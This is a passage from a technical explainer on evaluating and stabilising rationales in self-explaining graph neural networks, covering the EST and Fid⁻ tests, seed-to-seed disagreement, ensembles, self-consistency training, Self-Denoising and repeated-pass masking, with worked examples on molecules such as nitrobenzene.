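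A metric could do well on this benchmark by rejecting every rationale. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues therefore also tested models whose rationales contained all the relevant evidence, such as every red node in a negative graph. EST rejected 1% of these rationales on the coloured nodes and 1–7% on the digits. Suf rejected 35–93%, so its high scores on the known failures partly reflect a tendency to reject good rationales too.

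EST still accepted about half of the unrelated rationales on the coloured nodes. With more draws, EST's rejection rate for GSAT on that dataset rose to about 65%, while the rates for the other metrics in the experiment either did not rise or levelled off at about 17%. Graphs with a large majority of one colour probably account for many of the unrelated rationales that EST still accepted.

### False alarms, cost and padding

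Azzolin, Teso and colleagues designed EST to err toward false alarms, because they consider a false alarm less harmful than a misleading rationale that passes. Many of its altered graphs are unlike anything in the training data. Suppose the rationale for nitrobenzene is the nitro group. A draw leaves the benzene ring intact only if all six carbons and all six ring bonds are kept, which happens about once in 4,096 draws. Nearly every other draw gives the model a nitro group with scattered fragments of a ring.

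Taking the maximum makes this worse. If a model relies only on the rationale but gives an odd answer on 2% of such graphs, 50 draws will include at least one odd answer 64% of the time. The test also counts a prediction as changed if it becomes highly uncertain, such as a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The check on good rationales covered only the coloured nodes and the digits, so the false alarm rate for molecules is unknown. A rejection rate of 60% or 70% on molecules is therefore weaker evidence than the same rate on coloured nodes.

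Computation also limits the test. Fid⁻ needs one extra run of the model per graph, while EST with 50 draws needs 50. A complete search is impossible for all but tiny graphs. Extra draws catch more degenerate rationales, but they also give a good rationale more chances to fail.

Finally, like robust fidelity, EST can't detect when a rationale is padded with unnecessary nodes or edges. If a rationale passes a complete search, so does any larger rationale that contains it, because every extension of the larger one is also an extension of the smaller one.

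### What happens in ordinary training

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues then trained GSAT, SMGNN and DIR with their usual losses and chose settings that gave small rationales. The table gives accuracy and the percentage of rationales that each test rejected. For DIR, $k$ is the share of nodes it kept.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | Rejected by Fid⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | GSAT | 100.0 | 59.3 | 12.0 |
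| Coloured nodes | SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | 54.1 |
| Coloured nodes | DIR, $k$ = 1% | 98.0 | 70.2 | 27.7 |
| MNIST superpixels | GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| MNIST superpixels | SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | 68.9 |
| Mutagenicity | GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 | 50.7 |
| Mutagenicity | SMGNN | 77.9 | 75.2 | 61.9 |
| Sentences | GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sentences | SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| Sentences | DIR, $k$ = 10% | 82.5 | 49.5 | 37.8 |

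GSAT and SMGNN differed most clearly on the digits. GSAT selected the digit and some background, with an AUC of 82.5% against the known rationale. SMGNN selected background patches, and its AUC of 43.2% was below the 50% expected from guessing. SMGNN still classified 86.8% of the digits correctly, so it must have used evidence that its rationales left out.

The comparison between the two models is unfair because SMGNN's penalties on the digits were 100 times as strong as in the paper's other experiment with ordinary training, while GSAT's settings stayed the same. Some of SMGNN's scores were also nearly zero, so Azzolin, Teso and colleagues rescaled the scores in each graph to run from 0 to 1 before applying a cut-off of 0.5. If three patches scored 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, the last would become a 1 and enter the rationale, even though the classifier received almost the same tiny weight for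 all three. The 99.5% figure therefore may not hold for SMGNN under milder penalties. On the sentences, where SMGNN kept its original penalties, it selected emotional words and EST rejected only 4.3% of its rationales.

Strong penalties can't be the only cause, because GSAT had high rejection rates on two datasets with its settings unchanged. In one run on the coloured nodes, it selected roughly one red node for negative graphs and one blue node for positive graphs. These nodes are relevant, but they are trivial explanations that hide how the model compares the number of red and blue nodes. EST rejected 58.7% of these explanations, while Fid⁻ rejected only 0.9%.

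SMGNN came closer to the ideal code. In one run it selected the green and violet nodes for negative graphs and nothing for positive ones, so even an empty rationale can serve as a signal. Fid⁻ accepted all the negative rationales in that run, while EST rejected 99% of them. Fid⁻'s standard deviation across runs was 45 points, so it must have rejected far more in other runs, and an auditor who tested only one trained model could get either result.

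Cutting $k$, the share of nodes DIR keeps, from 50% to 1%, or about one node in these graphs, lowered accuracy on the coloured nodes by only two points. One node can't show a majority among dozens, so the choice of node must have conveyed the answer. In one run, DIR selected the violet node for negative graphs and usually a single blue node for positive ones. On the sentences, cutting $k$ from 60% to 10% also lowered accuracy by about two points. The rationales for negative sentences were then mostly the comma and the full stop, and those for positive sentences were often stop words such as "the". But small values of $k$ don't always work. DIR's accuracy fell to 53.5% on the molecules and 20.0% on the digits, although it already did poorly on the digits with a large $k$.

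On the molecules, GSAT and SMGNN highlighted individual atoms, such as carbons, instead of functional groups, and SMGNN sometimes gave the same rationale for opposite classes. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues acknowledge that these rationales are hard to judge by eye. Because broken molecules can cause false alarms, the rationales are suspicious but not clearly degenerate.

GSAT's perfect result on the sentences came from padding. It gave nearly every word a score close to 1, so the rationale was the whole sentence and no test could reject it.

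### Preventing codes during training

Researchers working on text had already encountered this problem. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues describe a 2019 proposal that trains an extra classifier to predict the label from the complement, and trains the extractor to make that as difficult as possible. In the colour example, a violet rationale leaves all the red and blue nodes in the complement, so the extra classifier could easily predict the label and the extractor would incur a high loss. But the extractor also has to remove shortcuts and redundant evidence from the complement, which makes the rationale larger and less selective.

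Azzolin, Teso and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because DIR also has a classifier for the complement and still produced degenerate rationales. But DIR's complement loss doesn't train the extractor, so DIR is a weak test of the idea. Another proposal is for the extractor and classifier to share one encoder. GSAT normally does this, but its rationales still hid the comparison of counts.

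## Rationales that change between training runs and between passes

A chemist who trains the same self-explaining GNN twice may get two different rationales for nitrobenzene, even if both models classify it correctly. Even with a single model, if the chemist feeds the rationale back in as a new input graph, the extractor may not select the same bonds again. Checking for either change takes little computation compared with testing every extension of a rationale, and doesn't require marked edges.

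### Training again with a different seed

A random seed determines a model's starting weights, the order of the training examples and the random draws used to sample edges. To test for seed effects, researchers keep the data and settings fixed, train several models with different seeds, and compare their rationales for the same test graphs.

In their 2025 paper on redundancy, Tai and colleagues compared rationales across ten training runs for each model and dataset. They measured disagreement by structural Hamming distance (SHD), which in its standard form counts the edges that are in one rationale but not the other. Larger graphs can have larger distances, so the figures are comparable only within a dataset.

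Suppose two models each select five of nitrobenzene's nine bonds. Both choose the nitro group's three bonds, but they add non-overlapping pairs of ring bonds. The distance (the number of bonds chosen by only one model) is four, and the overlap (shared bonds divided by all bonds chosen by either model) is 3/7, or 0.43. Two random sets of five bonds would have an average overlap of 0.40, so the models seem to agree barely more than chance would predict, even though they differ only in which ring bonds they chose.

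Like edges, the node features ranked as most important can change between runs. *GRAFT* (2026), which ranks the features a GNN relies on across a whole dataset, compared the top features from different seeds. The overlap was 1.00 for one combination of GNN and dataset, but only 0.11 for a graph attention network (GAT) on Citeseer.

### Why weak limits leave room for redundant edges

Tai and colleagues attribute the disagreement to redundancy, meaning edges in the rationale that aren't needed for the prediction. They trace the redundancy to size limits that are too weak, and give two reasons why researchers end up with weak limits.

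One reason rationales change between training runs is that graphs differ in the fraction of edges their rationales need. In dinitrobenzene, a rationale with both nitro groups needs half the bonds. If a model can keep half the bonds in every molecule, it can keep 15 in a molecule with 30 bonds and a single nitro group. The nitro group uses three of these, so the model can also keep 12 irrelevant bonds, which it can choose from the other 27 in about 17 million ways. Many of these choices may lead to almost the same prediction loss, so which one the model makes can depend on the random seed.

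The other reason is that researchers usually choose the penalty's strength by validation accuracy. Leaving out evidence lowers accuracy, but adding a few irrelevant bonds often doesn't, so they tend to choose weak penalties.

### Averaging over an ensemble

Tai and colleagues address this problem with an explanation ensemble, which averages the edge scores of several models trained with different seeds. For example, if five models all score a nitrogen–oxygen bond at about 0.9, the average is also about 0.9, but if one model scores a ring bond at 0.9 and the other four score it at 0.1, the average is 0.26. Averaging therefore suppresses edges that only a few models select, but it doesn't correct a mistake that all five make.

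According to Papernotes' summary of *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, the ensemble roughly halved the distance between rationales for SMGNN, the model with a size penalty. The distance fell from 10.4 to 5.0 on BA-2Motifs, from 16.1 to 8.6 on Benzene and from 12.7 to 6.2 on Mutagenicity. The AUC against the marked rationales rose from 84.4% to 91.4% on Benzene, but only from 99.3% to 99.6% on BA-2Motifs, where there was little room to improve.

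Part of the fall in distance may come from overlap between the ensembles. Ten trained models can form only two groups of five with no models in common. If researchers draw groups of five at random from the same ten, two groups share 2.5 models on average, so their averages agree more than those of newly trained ensembles would.

The ensemble also adds about 400% to the computation when it uses five models. Its average isn't the rationale of any one model, so including the scores of four others does little to help an auditor who wants to know why a particular model classified a molecule as mutagenic. In *Consensus-Driven Distillation for Trustworthy Explanations in Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the ensemble doesn't work with measures such as Fid⁻, which test a single model's explanation. They propose training one model to reproduce the consensus. This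 reduces the computation needed for predictions and makes fidelity measurable, but the new model's rationales don't explain the original five models.

### Feeding the rationale back in

Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Papernotes, compare two passes through the same model. The first pass gives a mask $M^{(1)}$ for the whole graph, and the second gives a mask $M^{(2)}$ for the rationale extracted in the first. The model is self-consistent when the two masks match. The masks differed mainly on edges marked as unimportant, while the scores of important edges were stable.

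Tai and colleagues state the link with faithfulness as

$$f(R) = f(G) \;\Longrightarrow\; e(R) = e(G)$$

where $R = e(G)$ is the rationale, $e$ is the extractor and $f$ is the whole model. In words, if the prediction stays the same when only the rationale is kept, then the rationale should also stay the same.

A rationale can change between passes even when the prediction stays the same. For example, the extractor might select the nitro group and two ring bonds on the first pass and only the nitro group on the second, while the classifier gives "mutagenic" the same probability both times.

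The reverse implication is the one that justifies training for self-consistency. Since $f(G) = g(e(G))$, where $g$ is the classifier, a model with $e(R) = e(G)$ must satisfy

$$f(R) = g(e(R)) = g(e(G)) = f(G)$$

If a model is perfectly self-consistent and its classifier receives only the rationale, the classifier gets the same input on both passes and gives the same output, which guarantees a perfect Fid⁻. Perfect self-consistency doesn't guarantee that the rationale is necessary, because neither pass tests the graph with the rationale removed. The Fid⁻ guarantee doesn't cover CAL, whose final classifier receives the whole graph.

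### Training for self-consistency

Tai and colleagues turn self-consistency into an extra stage of training:

1. Train a self-explaining GNN as usual.
2. Freeze the encoder that computes the node vectors.
3. For each graph, compute the first mask, feed the weighted graph back in and compute the second mask.
4. Adjust the scoring network and the classifier to lower the usual loss plus $\eta\,|M^{(1)} - M^{(2)}|$, where $\eta$ sets the weight of the new term.

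Scores near 0 or 1 are the easiest to keep stable because the sigmoid that produces them is nearly flat there. Suppose the second score may differ from the first by at most 0.05. If the first score is 0.5, the sigmoid's input on the second pass must fall within a range only 0.4 wide, but if the first score is 0.99, any input above about 2.75 is close enough. However, the new term is equally low whether every edge scores 1 or every edge scores 0, so training still needs a size penalty to lower the scores of irrelevant edges.

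The table gives some of the results. "Distance", as reported by Papernotes, is the distance between rationales from different seeds. "Changed predictions", from Tai and colleagues' May 2026 paper, is the percentage of graphs whose predicted class changes when the model receives only the rationale.

| Model and dataset | Distance before | Distance after | Distance after, with ensemble | Changed predictions before | Changed predictions after |
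|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMGNN, BA-2Motifs | 10.4 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| SMGNN, Benzene | 16.1 | 7.2 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| SMGNN, Mutagenicity | 12.7 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| GSAT, Benzene | 6.9 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| GSAT, Mutagenicity | 10.1 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The improvement in changed predictions is expected because the training targets it directly, and there was little room for improvement. The smaller distances are more interesting because the new loss compares two passes of one model, yet it also made separately trained models agree more. This fits the idea that irrelevant edges cause both kinds of disagreement. On Benzene, SMGNN's AUC also rose from 84.4% to 90.1%, close to the ensemble's 91.4% while running only one model.

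Stability doesn't always come from smaller rationales. After self-consistency training, GSAT's average edge score on Benzene rose from 57% to 74%, and its AUC still improved from 90.7% to 92.8%.

Without a size penalty, self-consistency training can fail by selecting nearly the whole graph as the rationale. GAT, used here as a self-explaining model, scores edges by attention and has no such penalty. After self-consistency training on Mutagenicity, its average edge score was 99.99%, so the rationale was practically the whole molecule. No predictions changed when the model received only the rationale, and the distance between seeds fell to 0.04, but the AUC fell from 91.7% to 81.8%.

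Adding a size penalty to GAT raised the AUC to 98.3%. But GAT with a size penalty is essentially SMGNN, and the results reported for the two are identical, so this isn't independent evidence that the training works.

### Why scores change on the second pass

The May 2026 paper examines why rationales change between passes. The extractor scores each edge using the vectors of its two end nodes, which depend on the surrounding graph. On the second pass, the mask has weakened some of the messages, so the vectors change and the scores can change too.

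In nitrobenzene, for example, the carbons in a ring bond receive full messages from the rest of the ring on the first pass. If the other ring bonds score 0.2, these carbons receive much weaker messages on the second pass, so the extractor scores the bond from vectors that describe a different neighbourhood.

This explains why scores can change but not why some stay the same. Tai and colleagues suggest that training divides edges into three groups. Some have a stable positive signal that keeps their scores high, some have a stable negative signal that keeps them low, and the rest have no stable signal, so their scores depend on the neighbourhood. A stable signal should come from something that masking doesn't alter, such as the elements at the two ends of a nitrogen–oxygen bond.

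To test this, they measured how much each edge's score and the scores of its neighbouring edges changed between passes in SMGNN on BA-2Motifs. Under weak size penalties, the two changes were more strongly correlated for unimportant edges than for important ones, as the hypothesis predicts.

The correlation may have a simpler cause. Neighbouring edges share a node, so a change in that node's vector affects both scores, whether or not the edges have a stable signal. BA-2Motifs is also an awkward choice of dataset because its nodes usually have identical features, so a house edge can't be recognised from its end nodes alone. Its score may be stable only because the other house edges also keep high scores, which leaves its neighbourhood almost unchanged.

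Tai and colleagues also derive a condition for the rationale to stay within a size budget $K$ with probability at least $q$:

$$K \ge |E_p|\mu_p + |E_n|\mu_n + |E_c|\left(\mu_c + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\tfrac{q}{1-q}}\right)$$

Here $E_p$, $E_n$ and $E_c$ are the edges with a positive signal, a negative signal and no stable signal, and each $\mu$ is a group's average score. The condition describes the trade-off, since a smaller budget leaves room for fewer high-scoring edges, but it is very loose. At $q = 0.8$, the square root is 2, so the budget must allow at least 1 for every edge without a stable signal. That budget would be enough anyway, because no edge can score above 1.

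They acknowledge that they infer the three groups from behaviour and can't identify them in the model's parameters, and that their analysis doesn't prove causation. The three groups remain a hypothesis, but the effect of masking on the neighbourhood follows directly from how these models work.

### Self-Denoising

If unstable scores are mostly noise, a method can lower them without retraining the extractor. Tai and colleagues call their correction Self-Denoising. For an edge with scores $m^{(1)}$ and $m^{(2)}$ on the two passes, the corrected score is

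$$\tilde{m} = \max\!\big(0,\ (1 - \eta\,|m^{(1)} - m^{(2)}|)\; m^{(1)}\big)$$

where $\eta$ now sets the strength of the correction. They recommend a value of 0.5 or 1 as a default.

In an invented case, a ring bond scores 0.80 and then 0.30, while a nitro bond scores 0.70 and then 0.68. With $\eta = 1$:

| Bond | First pass | Second pass | Change | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40 |
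| Nitro | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.70 × 0.98 = 0.69 |

The ring bond ranked first before the correction and ranks second after it. Any strength above about 0.26 would reverse their order.

The same formula can also turn a correct ranking into a wrong one. If the nitro bond scored 0.80 and then 0.50, while the ring bond scored 0.60 both times, their corrected scores would be 0.56 and 0.60. The formula also penalizes a rise as much as a fall. A bond that scores 0.30 and then 0.80, perhaps because the first pass removed a distraction, gets a corrected score of 0.15.

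In the experiments, such errors seem to have been less common than successful corrections. With GIN as the encoder, Self-Denoising raised the AUC in all 16 combinations of four self-explaining models and four datasets. The largest gain was 3.9 points, for GAT on Benzene, and the smallest was under 0.1. With two other types of GNN, GSAT's AUC on BA-2Motifs fell very slightly. The extra pass took 4–6% more time. Applying the correction before averaging five models gave better results than averaging alone.

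Accuracy also rose in 15 of the 16 combinations, by up to 8 points, after Tai and colleagues trained the classifier for ten more passes over the data. The exception was GSAT on BA-2Motifs, where accuracy was already 100%. The extra training may explain part of the rise. But accuracy was higher at moderate values of $\eta$ than at very large ones, which suggests that moderate corrections removed little useful evidence.

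The effect on faithfulness is less clear. For GAT on Mutagenicity, the share of predictions that changed when the model kept only the rationale rose from 0.4% to 1.2%. For CAL on Benzene, with a different type of GNN, it rose from 6.2% to 14.8%. Tai and colleagues attribute such results to the unfamiliar edge weights and to fidelity scores that favor padded rationales, so they rely mainly on AUC, which measures plausibility.

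An auditor has a more basic problem, because the ring bond carried 80% of its message, not 40%, when the classifier made its original prediction. The corrected mask may be a better guide to the chemistry, but it understates how much that bond could have influenced the prediction. To make the explanation match the prediction, the user has to rerun the classifier on the corrected mask and use the new output.

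### Repeated passes

Another group, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), developed a similar idea in *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection*. They pass the graph through GSAT's extractor several times and multiply the masks. In the invented case, two passes give the ring bond $0.80 \times 0.30 = 0.24$ and the nitro bond $0.70 \times 0.68 = 0.48$, so the order again reverses. Each pass can only lower a score or leave it unchanged, so if the extractor wrongly rejects an edge, later passes can't restore its score.

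On Spurious-Motif, where the base misleadingly correlates with the label, multiplying the old mask by the new one raised GSAT's AUC with GIN from 72.0% to 80.5% at the strongest correlation. Accuracy didn't improve (44.2% before, 44.0% after). When Cai and colleagues replaced the old mask with the new one instead, they found no consistent gain. The benefit therefore seems to come from requiring an edge to score well on every pass, not just from the extra pass.

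They also fine-tuned the model to make its masks match, which raised the AUC further in some settings. To support this, they prove that if the extractor is flexible enough to produce identical masks on every pass, at least one optimal solution has them. The proof doesn't show that a model with identical masks is likely to be good.

On the molecular dataset MolBACE, GSAT's ROC-AUC with GIN fell from 73.8% to 68.3% with repeated passes and to 61.8% after fine-tuning. Cai and colleagues report a rise from 77.6% to 96.9% on MolHIV, but this may reflect a switch from ROC-AUC to accuracy. Only about 3% of the test molecules inhibit HIV, so a model that always predicts "inactive" would be about 97% accurate.

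### Stable but wrong, different but right

A rationale that passes both tests can still be wrong. GAT's rationales were stable across seeds and passes, but they contained nearly the whole molecule. If a dataset contains a shortcut, ten models may all learn it and select the same irrelevant ring. *GRAFT* includes a baseline that selects features by their frequency. Its choices are identical for every seed because they don't depend on the GNN.

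A degenerate rationale can also be self-consistent. In the earlier example with red and blue nodes, the extractor selects the green node again when given only that node, because the red and blue counts tie at zero.

Models trained with different seeds can select different rationales without any of them being wrong. Suppose a molecule has a nitro group and an amino group, and a model can recognise it as mutagenic from either. Three of five models select the nitro group and two select the amino group. The rationales don't overlap, but each may be sufficient and accurately describe what its own model used. The ensemble gives the nitro group a score of about 0.6 and the amino group about 0.4. A cut-off of 0.5 would keep only the nitro group and hide that two models relied on the amino group.

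Checking which edges change can therefore help before treating the disagreement as noise. If a model's prediction stays the same after the researcher deletes the edges that only that model selected, those edges may be unnecessary. If the prediction changes, the model may be relying on different evidence from the others. Deleting the same number of random edges provides a baseline, as it does for fidelity scores.

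### Choosing how tight to make the limit

A looser size limit lets rationales include edges the prediction doesn't need, which makes them unstable and can also make them look more faithful. Before self-consistency training, reducing the input to the rationale changed GAT's predictions for only 0.4% of molecules in Mutagenicity, but the average edge score was 89%.

Tightening the limit reduces padding at first. But as the penalty grew in the BA-2Motifs experiment, the scores of important edges also began to depend on their neighbourhood. At the strongest penalty, where accuracy fell to 81%, this dependence could be greater for important edges than for unimportant ones. Instability can therefore mean that the limit is too loose or too tight.

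A single limit, like a fixed ratio, can be too loose for some graphs and too tight for others. When it is too tight, the model must drop real evidence or, if it has learned to, use the few edges it keeps as a code for the label.

Validation accuracy can't settle the choice of penalty strength, because a model can predict accurately with either a padded or a degenerate rationale. Training a few seeds at each of several strengths is more informative. Edges that stay at the top across seeds and over a range of penalties are less likely to be padding. The researcher still has to alter the graph around those edges, and then the edges themselves, to test whether the model relies on them.
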